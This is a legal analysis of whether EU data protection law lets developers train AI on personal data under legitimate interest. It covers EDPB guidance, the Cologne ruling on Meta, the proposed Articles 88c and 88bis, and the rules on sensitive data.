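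People can also withdraw their consent at any time. Wery (2026), in *Intérêt légitime et RGPD*, gives this as one reason companies should not seek consent by reflex. After a withdrawal, a developer can delete a post from its dataset but cannot easily remove what a model has already learned from the post.

Many websites use a file called robots.txt to tell automated programs which pages not to collect. According to *EDPB web scraping guidelines for generative AI*, a guide by the compliance vendor Secure Privacy, the EDPB does not regard the absence of this file as consent.

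A social network could ask its users for consent when they log in, but it may choose legitimate interest instead because the GDPR does not rank the legal bases. The choice greatly affects the size of the dataset, since consent limits the network to data from people who agree, while legitimate interest lets it use everyone's data except that of people who object.

### The three-step test

On 10 November 2026 the EDPB adopted its final guidance on this legal basis, two years after the draft. Under the EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2024* (2026), legitimate interest is not a "last resort", but companies should not choose it automatically because it seems less demanding. Before processing begins, the controller must assess and document three conditions, all of which it has to meet:

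1. The controller or a third party pursues a legitimate interest. The interest must be lawful, clearly articulated and present, not speculative.
2. The processing is necessary for that interest. It is not necessary if the controller could reasonably achieve the same result just as effectively by means that restrict people's rights less.
3. The interests, rights and freedoms of the data subjects do not override the legitimate interest. Lawyers call this the balancing test.

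An interest is the benefit the controller seeks, and a purpose is the specific aim of the processing. A developer's interest might be to offer a chat assistant, and its purpose to train the model behind it. The Court of Justice held in October 2024, in a case about the Dutch tennis association (C-621/22), that the interest can be purely commercial. Most AI developers therefore meet the first condition easily, and disputes are about necessity and balancing.

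How strict the necessity condition is depends on how well the alternative has to work. Under the guidelines, it must work "just as effectively". Models tend to improve with more text, so a smaller or synthetic dataset will often fail that standard. In *Huber* (C-524/06), an older case about a register of foreign nationals in Germany, an adviser to the Court of Justice proposed that the alternative need only work adequately. Under that test, a developer would have to explain why a model trained on less personal data would not be good enough. The adviser's view is not binding, but the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) cites it in a footnote.

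For the balancing test, the controller considers how the processing affects people, whether they could reasonably expect it, and what safeguards would reduce the harm. According to Wery, the final guidelines recognise commercial interests more clearly than the draft did, but accept that some interests weigh more than others. The controller can also count the benefits of the processing and the safeguards that the GDPR already requires.

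### How the EDPB applies the test to AI models

In Opinion 28/2024, the EDPB gives three examples of interests that may be legitimate: developing a conversational assistant, detecting fraud and improving the detection of security threats. It tells authorities to look closely at the amount of personal data involved when they assess necessity. If a developer could achieve its purpose with a model that involves no personal data, using personal data is unnecessary.

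In the opinion's balancing test, the EDPB considers people's interest in controlling their own data and the risk that a model will reveal what it has memorised about them. It also warns that indiscriminate collection could make people feel watched and lead them to censor themselves. The effect on people is more serious if the data concern finances or location, if the collection is very large, or if it includes children's data.

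Reasonable expectations depend on whether the data were public, what privacy settings the source offered, and whether people know their data are online. A line about AI in a privacy policy is not enough to establish them. The EDPB points to a 2023 judgment against Meta (C-252/21), in which the Court of Justice accepted that "product improvement" could be a legitimate interest but doubted that it could outweigh users' interests, given the scale of Meta's processing and users' inability to expect it.

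If the balance goes against the developer, it can add mitigating measures. It can replace names and email addresses in the training text with fake ones, or wait before using the collected data so that people have time to act. It can also offer an unconditional opt-out, whereas the GDPR's right to object normally requires people to give reasons relating to their particular situation.

In the opinion, the EDPB warned against confusing mitigating measures with measures the law already requires. If Wery reads the final guidelines correctly, the EDPB has since softened this position. Ordinary compliance, such as good security, would then help developers in the balancing test.

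### The draft guidelines on web scraping

In July 2026, the EDPB published more specific guidance, *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026). The guidelines cover private organisations that scrape other people's websites to train generative AI, or that obtain a dataset someone else has scraped. They do not cover a company's use of its own users' data. The consultation closed on 30 October, and Reed Smith does not expect a final version before the end of the year (*EDPB web scraping guidelines for AI*, 2026).

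The EDPB recommends measures at each stage, some to satisfy data minimisation and others to improve the developer's position in the balancing test:

| Stage | Measures in the draft guidelines |
|---|---|
| Before collection | Consider synthetic data; set precise criteria; filter out certain categories of data; skip websites that oppose scraping or typically contain those categories |
| After collection | Filter the text for recognisable patterns; replace real data with synthetic data; anonymise or delete personal data as soon as possible, and pseudonymise them |
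| Dealing with the people concerned | Provide more information; make it easier to exercise rights |
| Training and use | Limit memorisation, reproduction of training text and attacks on the model |

In Opinion 28/2024, the EDPB listed respect for robots.txt among the measures that could help a developer in the balancing test, but its draft guidelines list avoiding websites that clearly oppose scraping among the steps towards data minimisation, which is compulsory. A developer that ignores robots.txt when scraping could therefore break the law even if it passes the balancing test.

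Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026) objects to giving developers credit for output filters, which stop a system from displaying personal data. The data remain in the model's weights, so the balancing test rewards the developer's effort instead of measuring the effect on people. This objection is good for a model that anyone can download, since users can remove the filter, but weaker for one available only through the developer's service. For most people, the main risk is that someone obtains their data, and a working filter makes this less likely.

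Other critics want opposite changes. The American privacy group EPIC has asked the EDPB to go further, while Zyte, which sells scraping services, criticises the guidelines in *Why Europe’s new AI scraping guidelines miss the mark*.

### What happens to a model trained unlawfully

If a developer had no legal basis for training, an authority can fine it, temporarily restrict the processing or order it to erase the unlawful part of the dataset. If partial erasure is impossible, the authority can order the deletion of the whole dataset or even the model, provided this is proportionate. The EDPB suggests considering whether the developer could retrain the model instead.

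The consequences for later use depend on whether the model still contains personal data. If it does and the same company operates it, the original breach counts against that company when it relies on legitimate interest again. If another company deploys the model, it should first check, for instance, where the training data came from and whether an authority or court has found a breach. The EDPB expects more thorough checks where the risks are greater.

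If a developer trained a model unlawfully but can show that the finished model is anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to running it, and the earlier breach does not make its operation unlawful. An authority can still punish the training. This gives developers a reason to remove personal data from their models, but a company may be able to keep the commercial benefit of unlawful training if its model passes the test for anonymity.

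### The Cologne decision on Meta

In its judgment of 23 May 2025 (case 15 UKl 2/25), the Higher Regional Court of Cologne applied the three-step test to Meta's plan to train its AI on public posts from Facebook and Instagram. Verbraucherzentrale NRW, a German consumer association, had sought an injunction and has published the judgment.

Meta had first announced the plan on 10 June 2024, with training due to start on 26 June. It postponed the start after the Irish authority and others raised concerns, and the Irish authority then asked the EDPB for Opinion 28/2024. In April 2025 Meta set a new start date of 27 May. It planned to use public posts, comments, photos and videos from adults' accounts, after removing some identifying details, and to let users object. The association did not challenge Meta's separate plan to train on users' conversations with its AI.

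The court accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest in offering an assistant adapted to regional customs. The association disputed that the training was necessary, proposing that Meta use anonymised or synthetic data, or train only on conversations with the AI. It also argued that Meta must justify every data point. The judges found no alternative reliable enough. They reasoned that if legitimate interest can in principle cover AI training, as the EDPB accepts, courts must not impose conditions that no developer could meet.

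The court had more doubts about the balancing test. In Meta's favour, anyone could already read the posts or find them through a search engine, so training would seldom expose people to new social or professional harm. However, the model might memorise personal data, and Meta would have only a limited ability to delete it afterwards.

The judges also rejected part of Meta's argument about what users should expect. They held that users had to expect AI training only on posts made from 26 June 2024 onwards, and that other companies' web scraping did not change this. For older posts, the court relied on the fact that users had about six weeks to make their posts private or to object.

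The reasoning is weakest for people who appear in someone else's posts. A woman in a friend's photograph could not prevent its use unless the friend acted, and schools, clubs and companies could not object for their accounts at all. The judges acknowledged this but considered the interference fairly slight, partly because information that appears only once tends to get lost in a very large dataset. This is true of most such information, but Carlini and colleagues showed with GPT-2 that a model can sometimes reproduce text that occurred in only one training document.

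The court gave Meta's interest additional weight because the AI Act sets the goal of making the EU a leader in trustworthy AI. That reasoning is debatable, since the judges also found that Meta's model served mainly commercial purposes. They allowed the training even though the posts contained sensitive data, but they would have to reconsider their grounds for this in full proceedings.

Freshfields (2025), a law firm, considers the ruling convincing, but Hamburg's data protection commissioner was more sceptical. Taylor Wessing's *Meta vs Verbraucherzentrale NRW* (2025) states, citing press reports, that he had opened urgent proceedings to stop training on German users' data for at least three months. At the hearing he accepted that legitimate interest could cover newer posts, but thought that users could expect the training only from about 27 May 2025.

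Another objection concerns the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that restricts how the largest platforms combine personal data from different services. The court held that putting Facebook and Instagram posts into one unstructured dataset did not count as combining them, because Meta did not link the data of individual users. It acknowledged that some German scholars disagree, and facultas (2025), an Austrian legal update, treats the question as unsettled.

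The judgment is final in the urgent procedure, but the parties can still bring full proceedings, according to heise's *Urgent decision*. The judgment has limited value as a precedent because Meta had to show only that its factual claims were more likely true than not, and the judges could not refer questions to the Court of Justice.

### Supervision in Ireland

The Irish data protection authority, Meta's lead privacy regulator in the EU, made recommendations on the plan but issued no formal decision. Meta responded with measures that included the opt-out and the removal of identifying details. The authority then let the training go ahead and told Meta to report in October 2025 on whether the measures worked.

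*Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), by Ireland's Data Protection Commission, explains this approach, drawing on the commission's supervision of AI products from 2021 to 2025. Companies volunteer to discuss a product before they launch it in Europe, and the commission tries to influence the design. The paper reports that discussions about AI increased significantly over the period, partly because of generative AI.

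Early advice is particularly useful for AI because changing a dataset before training is much easier than removing data from a finished model. But advice given to one company does not set a precedent for others, and the people whose data is used get no formal decision to challenge in court. The authority publishes its general observations on legal basis, the right to object and data minimisation, but this only partly makes up for these problems.

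### Scraping a discussion forum

Suppose a company scrapes a home repair forum to build a general chat assistant. Anyone can read the forum without an account, and it does not block AI scrapers. Its members use nicknames. Some posts date from 2008, and many name landlords or builders.

The company must first describe its interest precisely. "Improving AI" is too vague, but "developing an assistant that answers practical questions in German and French" should be specific enough. The interest must also be lawful, so the company has to check other rules, such as copyright.

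Next, the company must consider which personal data it needs for this purpose. A model can learn how to fix a leaking tap from advice that doesn't identify who gave it. The company therefore has no good reason to collect profile pages, and it should strip out nicknames, telephone numbers and street addresses. It should also check whether licensed or synthetic text would work as well. If neither would, it can probably show that it needs the text of the posts.

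The balancing test is harder to meet. Someone who posted in 2008 could not have expected their public data to be scraped for AI. The Cologne judges thought that people may have had to expect this since ChatGPT launched in November 2022. According to Slaughter and May's *Caught in the web*, the EDPB also accepts that people may now be more aware of it, although their expectations vary with the type of website.

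For older posts, Meta emailed its users and let them object. The scraping company has no such contact with forum members. It could ask the forum's operator to post a notice, offer an opt-out by nickname and wait several weeks before training. If the operator refuses, few members will hear about the opt-out, so it will do little to justify the training. The builders named in complaints may never have visited the forum, so the company should replace their names.

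With these measures, the company has a reasonable case for using posts from 2023 onwards. Its case for the older posts is doubtful unless the operator helps. Other facts could change the result:

| If instead... | Effect on the assessment |
|---|---|
| The forum uses robots.txt, logins or CAPTCHAs (tests to keep out automated programs) to oppose AI scraping | Strongly against the company, which cannot rely on the posts being public |
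| The forum has told members that others may use their posts to train AI | For the company, especially for posts written after the notice |
| The forum is for people with a particular illness | The company also needs an exception to the ban on processing health data |
| Many members are teenagers | Against the company, because children's interests weigh more |
| The company wants a model that profiles or imitates members | Strongly against the company, because it would be using the data to target individuals |
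| The company plans to publish the model's weights | Against the company, because users could remove its output filters |
| The forum's operator trains the model itself | Easier to justify, because it can inform members directly and let them object |

Pinsent Masons makes the point about robots.txt and logins. It adds that platforms are in a stronger position to do their own training on users' posts if they have been open with users about wider commercial uses.

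### What remains unsettled

When the Irish authority asked for Opinion 28/2024, it told the EDPB that national authorities had no common position on these questions. The EDPB's guidance has narrowed the differences but leaves the balancing test to be assessed case by case. The Cologne judges and the Hamburg commissioner considered the same plan but differed by eleven months on when users should have expected AI training.

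It is also unclear how far an authority may replace a company's assessment of the balance with its own when the law leaves the company room for judgement, a question Wery raises. This affects developers more than it affects most other companies, because an authority that disagrees after training may order them to delete an expensive model.

National law adds to the differences. Italy's data protection code prohibits the use of data processed in breach of the rules. The EDPB notes that such provisions may affect how authorities respond to unlawful training, so a model that one country allows to stay in use could face enforcement action in another.

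The European Commission says its proposed article on legitimate interest for AI is meant to provide legal certainty. There is little dispute that legitimate interest can cover AI training, and the EDPB, the Hamburg commissioner and the Cologne court all accept that it can. Certainty is still needed on how to treat old posts, people who cannot object, and safeguards that only hide memorised data, because these bodies leave those questions open or disagree about them.

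## The proposed article on legitimate interest for AI

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed Article 88c, which would state in the GDPR that a company can rely on legitimate interest when it needs personal data to develop or operate AI. The first part of the article refers to Article 6(1)(f), the existing provision on legitimate interest, and the second part lists safeguards. EU governments rejected the article in spring 2026 but brought it back in the autumn as Article 88bis, without most of the safeguards.

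Regulators and courts already accept that AI training can be a legitimate interest, so the dispute is about whether the new article would also influence the balancing test.

### The Commission's text, clause by clause

The article covers processing that is necessary for the controller's interests "in the context of the development and operation" of AI. Development includes collecting and filtering data, training a model and testing it. Operation means using the finished product, for example when a chatbot reads a customer's letter or a bank's model scores a loan application. The phrase "in the context of" is loose enough that a company storing old customer records in case it trains a model one day might argue that the storage is already part of development. The company would still have to show that it needs the records.

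Article 88c uses the AI Act's definition of "AI system". That definition covers machine-based systems that work with some autonomy and infer from their input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. It includes chatbots, spam filters, recommendation feeds and software that ranks job applicants. Article 88c also covers an "AI model", but the AI Act defines that term only for general-purpose models, so it is unclear how simple a statistical model can be and still count as an AI model.

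Under the article, such processing "may" serve a legitimate interest "where appropriate". The Commission did not define "appropriate", but the phrase probably excludes cases where another legal basis fits better. Public authorities, for instance, cannot use legitimate interest for their official tasks. An accompanying recital adds that the controller must still meet all the other conditions of Article 6(1)(f) and the GDPR's general principles.

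The proposed article makes an exception where other EU or national laws "explicitly require consent". The Digital Markets Act requires it when the largest platforms combine personal data from different services, and the ePrivacy Directive requires it for much of the information stored on people's phones. The word "explicitly" could cause disputes about laws from which courts have only inferred a consent requirement.

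A second exception applies where the interests or fundamental rights of the data subject override those of the controller, "in particular where the data subject is a child". These words come almost unchanged from Article 6(1)(f). Repeating them creates no new duty but makes it hard to argue that Article 88c replaces the balancing test. The drafting is careless because the word "and" joins the two exceptions. Read literally, this would mean that a person's rights matter only if another law also requires consent, though no court is likely to read it that way.

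The Commission then lists four safeguards:

- **Data minimisation** when the developer selects its sources and when it trains and tests the model. The developer would have to justify including a website or an archive at the outset, and could not rely only on filtering the text later.
- **Protection against disclosure** of personal data that remain in the model.
- **Enhanced transparency**, which the article does not define but which presumably means telling people more than the GDPR already requires.
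- **An unconditional right to object**, which people could use without giving reasons.

A developer may not have to provide all four measures. The phrase "shall be subject to" makes appropriate measures mandatory, but the list is introduced by "such as", which suggests that the four are examples. The recitals add to the doubt because they mention transparency and the unconditional right to object among the factors a controller should consider in the balancing test, alongside respect for technical signals against AI use and privacy-preserving training methods. If these are only factors, a developer could leave one out and compensate with another.

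Under the same recital, the controller should consider whether its interest benefits the data subject "and society at large". The examples are detecting bias, making a useful system's outputs accurate and safe, and improving access to services. Developers of general-purpose models could cite at least one of these for almost any training run. The recital therefore comes closer than any other part of the Commission's proposal to favouring developers in the balancing test.

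### How the article disappeared and came back

According to ztfr.eu's commentary *The Digital Omnibus and AI*, Article 88c survived into the Council's working text before member states explicitly rejected it in the compromise of 15 April 2026. Deleting the article would not have stopped developers from using Article 6(1)(f), as they do now, and the decision turned out not to be definitive. The headline of Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* was overstated on both points.

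On 21 May the Cypriot presidency circulated another draft, and accounts of it conflicted. Barczentewicz listed the legitimate-interest basis for AI among the reforms the draft deleted. Tar and Newman (2026) reported for the news service MLex that one of the main additions was language suggesting AI may rely on legitimate interest.

The Council of the EU's draft, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), resolves most of the conflict. The new language is in recital 33a. Because a recital cannot create a legal basis, governments could add it while still rejecting the article.

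Recital 33a follows Article 88c closely. It keeps "where appropriate", both exceptions and the mention of children. It also contains an obvious slip, since it would have developers protect people "against non-disclosure" of retained data, when the danger is disclosure. But there are three differences of substance:

- Processing for AI "may be regarded as carried out for a legitimate interest". The GDPR already uses this formula in recital 47, for direct marketing.
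- The controller must choose the most appropriate legal basis. The draft gives the example of public authorities, which may have to rely on a task in the public interest.
- The list of safeguards ends after data minimisation and protection against disclosure. Enhanced transparency and the unconditional right to object are missing from it.

Under recital 47 of the GDPR, direct marketing may be regarded as a legitimate interest, but this is not read to mean that every marketing campaign passes the balancing test. The GDPR also gives people an unconditional right to stop the use of their data for direct marketing. The Commission proposed the same right for AI, whereas recital 33a adopts recital 47's permissive wording but omits the right.

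In September the Irish presidency, which had taken over in July, turned the provision back into an article. The draft leaked, and noyb's *KI* published it on 21 September with a sharp critique. Two days later ETUCE's *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026), a statement by the European federation of education unions, complained that the draft had removed the Commission's "exclusion for children" and its protections on data minimisation, transparency and the right to object.

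ETUCE is right about the missing text but overstates its effect on children. The Commission's proposal never excluded children's data and only repeated the mention of children in Article 6(1)(f), which, as ETUCE acknowledges, remains in force. The general duties on data minimisation and transparency also remain. The more serious losses are the protections that would have gone beyond the current GDPR, above all the unconditional right to object.

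The governments adopted Article 88bis as part of their mandate on 21 October. According to Cornelißen, it essentially permits the processing of personal data to develop and operate an AI system or model on the basis of a legitimate interest under Article 6(1)(f). The article also refers to the existing Article 21, which contains the ordinary right to object, and Article 24, which requires controllers to take appropriate measures to comply with the GDPR and to be able to prove that they do.

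| | Commission, Article 88c | May draft, recital 33a | Council mandate, Article 88bis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Binding article | Explanatory recital | Binding article |
| Activities | Development and operation | Development and deployment | Development and operation |
| Balancing test | Repeated in the text | Repeated in the text | Applies through Article 6(1)(f) |
| Children | Mentioned | Mentioned | Covered by Article 6(1)(f) |
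| Data minimisation | Specific duty for AI | Specific duty for AI | General GDPR duty |
| Transparency | Enhanced | General GDPR duty | General GDPR duty |
| Right to object | Unconditional | Ordinary right | Ordinary right, whatever the legal basis |

noyb's *AI*, a statement published two days after the governments' decision, argues that the references to Articles 21 and 24 add nothing because both provisions would apply anyway. For training based on legitimate interest, this is correct. But according to Cornelißen, the right to object would apply to AI processing on any legal basis. Today it covers only legitimate interest and tasks in the public interest. If Cornelißen reads the text correctly, someone whose bank used AI to process data under a contract would gain a right to object that they do not have now. This is a real addition, although it does nothing for the people whose posts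 end up in a training set.

The Council also wants the Commission to report on whether the obligations are proportionate for small and medium-sized companies, as *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* notes. The report would not change the obligations by itself, but it could lead to further relief for developers.

### Does the article confirm the law or change the balance?

Max Schrems, the Austrian lawyer who founded noyb, calls the Council's text "a digital expropriation of Europeans". According to noyb, companies could use almost any data they have collected over decades, including data about people who were never their customers, as long as the use was related to AI. Companies would not have to ask for consent, it says, and the profits of AI companies would "typically trump" the right to privacy.

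Everything here depends on the claim about what would typically happen. Companies can already train on personal data without consent, so the absence of consent cannot be what changes. noyb does not spell out each step of its argument, but the argument needs something like the following premises:

1. Article 88bis connects processing in the context of AI with legitimate interest in general terms, whatever the purpose of the system or the age of the data.
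2. Lawmakers normally intend a new article to have some effect.
3. AI development already qualifies as a legitimate interest in principle, so the effect must lie in the other two conditions, necessity and balancing.
4. The article contains no new safeguard that would strengthen the position of the people in the data.
5. Authorities and courts would therefore presume that the developer's interest prevails.

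Defenders of the article can answer that Article 88bis refers to Article 6(1)(f), which requires necessity and balancing, so a company relying on it must still satisfy both. Cornelißen takes this view, and *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, though critical of the mandate, also reports that Article 6 remains the legal basis. On this reading the second premise is too strong, because lawmakers sometimes write down what courts and regulators already accept. The ztfr.eu commentary reached the same conclusion about the Commission's version, which it says "clarifies, but it does not transform". It adds that people generally do not expect companies to train models on their data, and that this would still count against the developer.

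noyb's statements do not make quite the same claim throughout. In September noyb wrote that companies would no longer have to balance interests case by case, and then that the balancing would favour AI in almost all cases. In October noyb wrote both that an overriding interest would be assumed automatically and that profits would typically prevail. A rule that abolishes the balancing test is very different from one that gives developers an advantage in it. The reference to Article 6(1)(f) makes abolition unlikely. An advantage is much more plausible, and ETUCE limits itself to this version when it warns of a "legislative presumption" that AI processing has significant value for society.

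The best evidence for such an advantage is the Cologne judgment, in which the court gave Meta's interest additional weight because of the AI Act's goals. If a court can do that on the basis of another law's general aims, it can do so more easily on the basis of a GDPR article about AI and legitimate interest. The drafting history also supports this view. In May, the governments had a recital that confirmed that legitimate interest was available and repeated the balancing test. By October, they had chosen a binding article with fewer protections, and a developer's lawyer could argue that the change was deliberate.

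The case for the article is mostly about legal certainty. In *Keep the Digital Omnibus true to its promise* (2026), a general appeal for simplification, European tech associations describe clear and consistent EU rules as a precondition for both business growth and a high level of privacy. Legal certainty is a reasonable concern for a developer that serves 27 countries and could lose an expensive model if an authority disagrees with its assessment. Cornelißen writes that developers' use of legitimate interest has been legally disputed and that the article would settle the matter.

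The proposed article would settle only the part of the law that is already fairly clear. The EDPB's draft guidelines on web scraping describe legitimate interest as a basis that private organisations often use to collect training data. This gives little support to the idea that developers need a new article to train lawfully, or to the idea that training without consent is in itself an expropriation. The joint opinion of the EDPB and the EDPS backed the general aim of simplification, but it raised significant concerns about the proposal and strongly urged lawmakers not to adopt the changed definition of personal data. Supporters therefore cannot cite it as an endorsement of the omnibus.

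If the article leaves the balancing test untouched, developers will know no more than before about how the test applies to old posts, children or people who cannot object. The article can make the outcome more predictable only by specifying what developers must do or by favouring one side. The Commission's list of safeguards did the first, at least in part, because a developer could have used it as a checklist. The Council removed most of the list, which made its article shorter but less useful for predicting the outcome.

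Some of the people who would apply the rule are uneasy about it. *Compliance experts warn EU AI proposal could weaken data privacy* (Kitson, 2026) reports a survey by Ireland's Compliance Institute in which 64 per cent of 114 senior compliance professionals in financial services opposed letting organisations use personal data for AI without first getting consent. The sample is small and comes from one sector in one country. The survey does not measure opposition to a change in the law, since the GDPR already allows such use if the company passes the three-step test, but it suggests that many professionals would not treat AI training as an ordinary use of legitimate interest.

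Article 88bis would probably not remove the balancing test, but it would help developers in close cases. The Commission's version carries less of this risk because it repeats the test and adds safeguards. Governments that only want to confirm the current law could add a sentence requiring the controller to carry out and document the full assessment in each case. Their willingness to accept it in trilogue would be good evidence of what they intend.

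### A special rule for one technology

Recital 15 of the GDPR states that protection "should be technologically neutral and should not depend on the techniques used". Article 88bis appears to contradict this because it is specific to AI. Suppose two insurers predict claims from the same customer files, one with a table of risk factors written by its staff and the other with a trained model. Only the second could cite the article, although the customers may care little about the difference. The first would also have an incentive to add an AI component, and noyb expects companies to invoke the article for any project that has one.

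Supporters can reply that the GDPR already mentions particular uses of data. Its recitals describe fraud prevention, direct marketing and network security as actual or possible legitimate interests, and the regulation has a special rule for decisions based solely on automated processing. Lawmakers may address a technology that raises an unusual practical problem, and few other activities require data from millions of people whom the controller cannot contact.

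These precedents are weaker than they look. Fraud prevention and marketing are purposes whose benefits and harms can be assessed, whereas AI is a means of pursuing nearly any purpose, from diagnosing cancer to selling shoes. The rule on automated decisions does depend on a technique, but it gives people additional protection because of it. One could defend Article 88c on similar grounds because it has four safeguards. Article 88bis keeps the special treatment for developers but offers little special protection in return, so the objection applies to it more strongly.

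A rule based on purposes would avoid most of the problem. For example, lawmakers could recognise training general-purpose models on public text as a possible legitimate interest and list the conditions for it. The rule would still concern AI, but it would not apply to every company that replaces a formula with a model.

### The reach of "operation"

The practical argument for the article is that developers cannot ask for consent from everyone whose data they use to train AI. This does not automatically justify the same rule for operating an AI system, because the operator usually deals with the person directly. A bank can rely on its contract with a loan applicant, and a shop can ask customers whether they want personalised recommendations.

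Operating an AI system could also have more serious consequences for people than training one. Training on a forum post rarely affects its writer, but a system in use may rank her application or monitor her work. ETUCE fears that teachers will face more workplace surveillance, profiling and algorithmic management. It also expects education companies to develop commercial systems using pupils' records, which can reveal special educational needs and family circumstances.

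ETUCE's claim that companies "will be able to exploit" the data is too strong, because several legal obstacles would remain. Neither version of the article would repeal purpose limitation, so a company would still have to consider whether training is compatible with the purpose for which a school collected the records. A supplier that acts as the school's processor cannot simply use the records for its own product. The restrictions on automated decisions also remain, as do the AI Act's prohibitions, which include most uses of emotion recognition at work and in schools. ETUCE's concern about a weaker balancing test is sound, since many ordinary workplace and classroom tools would not face any of these obstacles.

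There is also a good reason to mention operation. Running a model that still contains personal data is itself processing, and users type in information about other people, such as a colleague's email they want summarised. If the article covered only development, companies might infer that these uses have a weaker legal basis.

A narrower clause could cover personal data that remain in a model and data about third parties that users happen to enter, and leave scoring, ranking and monitoring to the general rules. The Council of the EU's May draft already makes a similar distinction elsewhere, as its exception for leftover sensitive data does not cover sensitive data collected through prompts.

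### The Charter of Fundamental Rights

The Charter ranks above the GDPR, and the Court of Justice can annul EU legislation that conflicts with it. Article 8 gives everyone the right to protection of their personal data. It requires fair processing for specified purposes, on the basis of consent "or some other legitimate basis laid down by law". Under Article 52, any limitation of a Charter right must have a basis in law, respect the essence of the right, and be necessary and proportionate to an aim of general interest or to the rights of others.

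AI training without consent does not in itself violate the Charter, because Article 8 allows other legal bases. But if Article 88bis created a general presumption in favour of developers, that presumption would apply regardless of the system's purpose, whose data were used and how old the data were. Lawmakers would struggle to show that such a broad limitation was necessary, especially since the Commission's own proposal contained milder alternatives.

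Earlier judgments support this concern. In 2011, the Court held in *ASNEF* (C-468/10 and C-469/10) that member states may give guidance on the balancing of interests but may not fix the result for whole categories of data without leaving room for the circumstances of an individual case. The Spanish rule at issue was too strict towards companies, but the Court repeated the principle in a 2023 case about German credit scoring (C-634/21), where national law was said to permit the processing. These judgments bind national parliaments, while the EU legislature is free to amend the GDPR. However, case-by-case balancing also makes legitimate interest proportionate under the Charter, so EU lawmakers could not safely remove it either.

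According to noyb, the Commission prepared the omnibus without a fundamental rights assessment. This would not by itself make Article 88bis invalid, but it would leave the institutions with less evidence to defend the article if someone challenged it in court. In *Volker und Markus Schecke* (C-92/09 and C-93/09), the Court struck down EU rules on publishing the names of people who received farm subsidies, partly because the institutions had not shown that they had considered less intrusive methods.

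The Charter argument partly weakens the prediction of an expropriation. When a law has two possible meanings, the Court prefers the one compatible with the Charter. If a presumption in favour of developers would be unlawful, the Court has a strong reason to read the article as a mere confirmation. But a case may take years to reach the Court. In the meantime, national authorities and courts would have to apply their own reading of the article, and developers could train several generations of models.

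### Fifteen-year-old posts on a social network

Suppose a social network wants to train a chat assistant on its users' public posts from 2011. It has removed sensitive data, and the Digital Markets Act does not apply to it. Pavel wrote some of the posts and still logs in every week. Marta was 16 when she wrote hers. She abandoned her account in 2014, and the email address attached to it no longer works. One of her posts makes fun of a classmate, Jonas, who has never had an account.

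Under current law, the network can show a legitimate interest in building the assistant. It must also show that training is compatible with its original purpose in collecting the posts, which was to display them to other users. Necessity is harder to show than it would be for recent posts, because text from 2011 contains little that an assistant needs to know about the world of 2026. The network would have to explain what the old posts add, such as regional expressions that are rare in newer ones.

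In the balancing test, none of the three could have expected this use in 2011. The Cologne judges relied on advance notice in their reasoning about Meta's older posts. That reasoning could apply to Pavel if the network notifies him in the app. It applies poorly to Marta, who was a minor at the time and whom no message will reach, and not at all to Jonas. A cautious network would leave out dormant accounts and remove the names of people mentioned in posts. The Cologne court might not require this, since it considered the effect on people in other users' posts fairly slight.

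**Under the Commission's text**, the network would carry out the same assessment, with additional duties if the listed safeguards are compulsory. It would have to justify choosing the 2011 archive before training, and Pavel could object without giving reasons. Enhanced transparency might require a public campaign, which would have a small chance of reaching Marta or Jonas. The clause on children applies where the data subject "is" a child, and Marta is now about 31. One can argue that her age when she wrote the posts should count, because she was least able to foresee the consequences then, but the wording does not settle this.

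**Under the Council's text**, the result depends on the dispute about the balancing test. If Article 88bis only confirms the law, the network is in the same position as today. Pavel has the ordinary right to object, which requires reasons relating to his situation. The network could offer him an unconditional opt-out to improve its position in the balancing test. Marta and Jonas still have a good argument against the use of their data.

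If courts read the article as a presumption, the network would start with an advantage. Pavel's posts would almost certainly be available for training. Marta would have to show that her age and lack of notice outweigh the network's interest, and Jonas would have to rely on the content of a post he may not know exists. noyb's warning about material people shared on social networks decades ago would then be largely correct for public posts, but less certain for private messages, because separate rules on the confidentiality of communications may require consent.

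For Pavel, the timing of his objection may matter more than the choice of text. According to ztfr.eu, there is no obvious way to extract one person's contribution from a trained model. He can keep his posts out of the training by objecting beforehand, but if he learns about the assistant only after its launch, even an unconditional right to object may do little more than keep them out of the next version.

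## Sensitive data in training sets and models

A developer that passes the balancing test may still be forbidden to train on a post about someone's illness, because health data and the other special categories also need an exception under Article 9. The Court of Justice confirmed this requirement in a 2023 case about a German medical service (C-667/21). The existing exceptions are poorly suited to web scraping, so the Commission proposed a new one for AI in Articles 9(2)(k) and 9(5). The Council kept it in a narrower form.

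### How far the ban reaches

The Court reads the special categories broadly. *OT* (C-184/20, 2022) concerned a Lithuanian law under which an ethics commission published officials' declarations of interests online, including the name of a spouse or partner. Although names are not on the Article 9 list, the Court held that publishing the partner's name counted as processing special category data because readers could deduce the official's sexual orientation from it. In *Lindenapotheke* (C-21/23, 2024), it treated orders for medicines from an online pharmacy as health data, even when the medicines needed no prescription and the customer might be buying for someone else.

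On this reading, a training set contains far more sensitive data than a search for diagnoses would find, because a wedding announcement can reveal sexual orientation and a parish newsletter can reveal religion.

The 2023 judgment against Meta (C-252/21) made the Article 9 ban harder for developers to comply with. Meta had collected data about its users' visits to other websites and apps, some of which dealt with sensitive subjects. The Court held that the ban applies regardless of whether the information is correct or the company was looking for it. If a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them when collecting them, a single sensitive item brings the whole set under the ban. According to ztfr.eu, a strict reading of Article 9 would make large-scale AI training permanently unlawful.

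The most useful existing exception is for data that the person has "manifestly made public". It covers a politician's party membership and probably what a woman blogs about her own cancer under her own name, but not what a neighbour writes about her cancer. The EDPB's ChatGPT taskforce warned in a 2024 report that public access alone does not prove that the data subject made the data public. It accepted that a developer can hardly examine a large scrape case by case, and recommended filtering out sensitive categories during collection and immediately afterwards. Filtering reduces the amount of sensitive data, but under the Meta judgment even one remaining item is a problem.

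### The search-engine argument

Search engines faced this difficulty first. In *GC and Others* (C-136/17), decided in 2019, four people had asked Google to remove links to pages about them from its results. The subjects of these pages included a politician's private life, a link to the Church of Scientology and a conviction for sexual assault. If the ban had applied to Google as it does to a newspaper's website, Google would have needed an exception for every sensitive page before indexing it.

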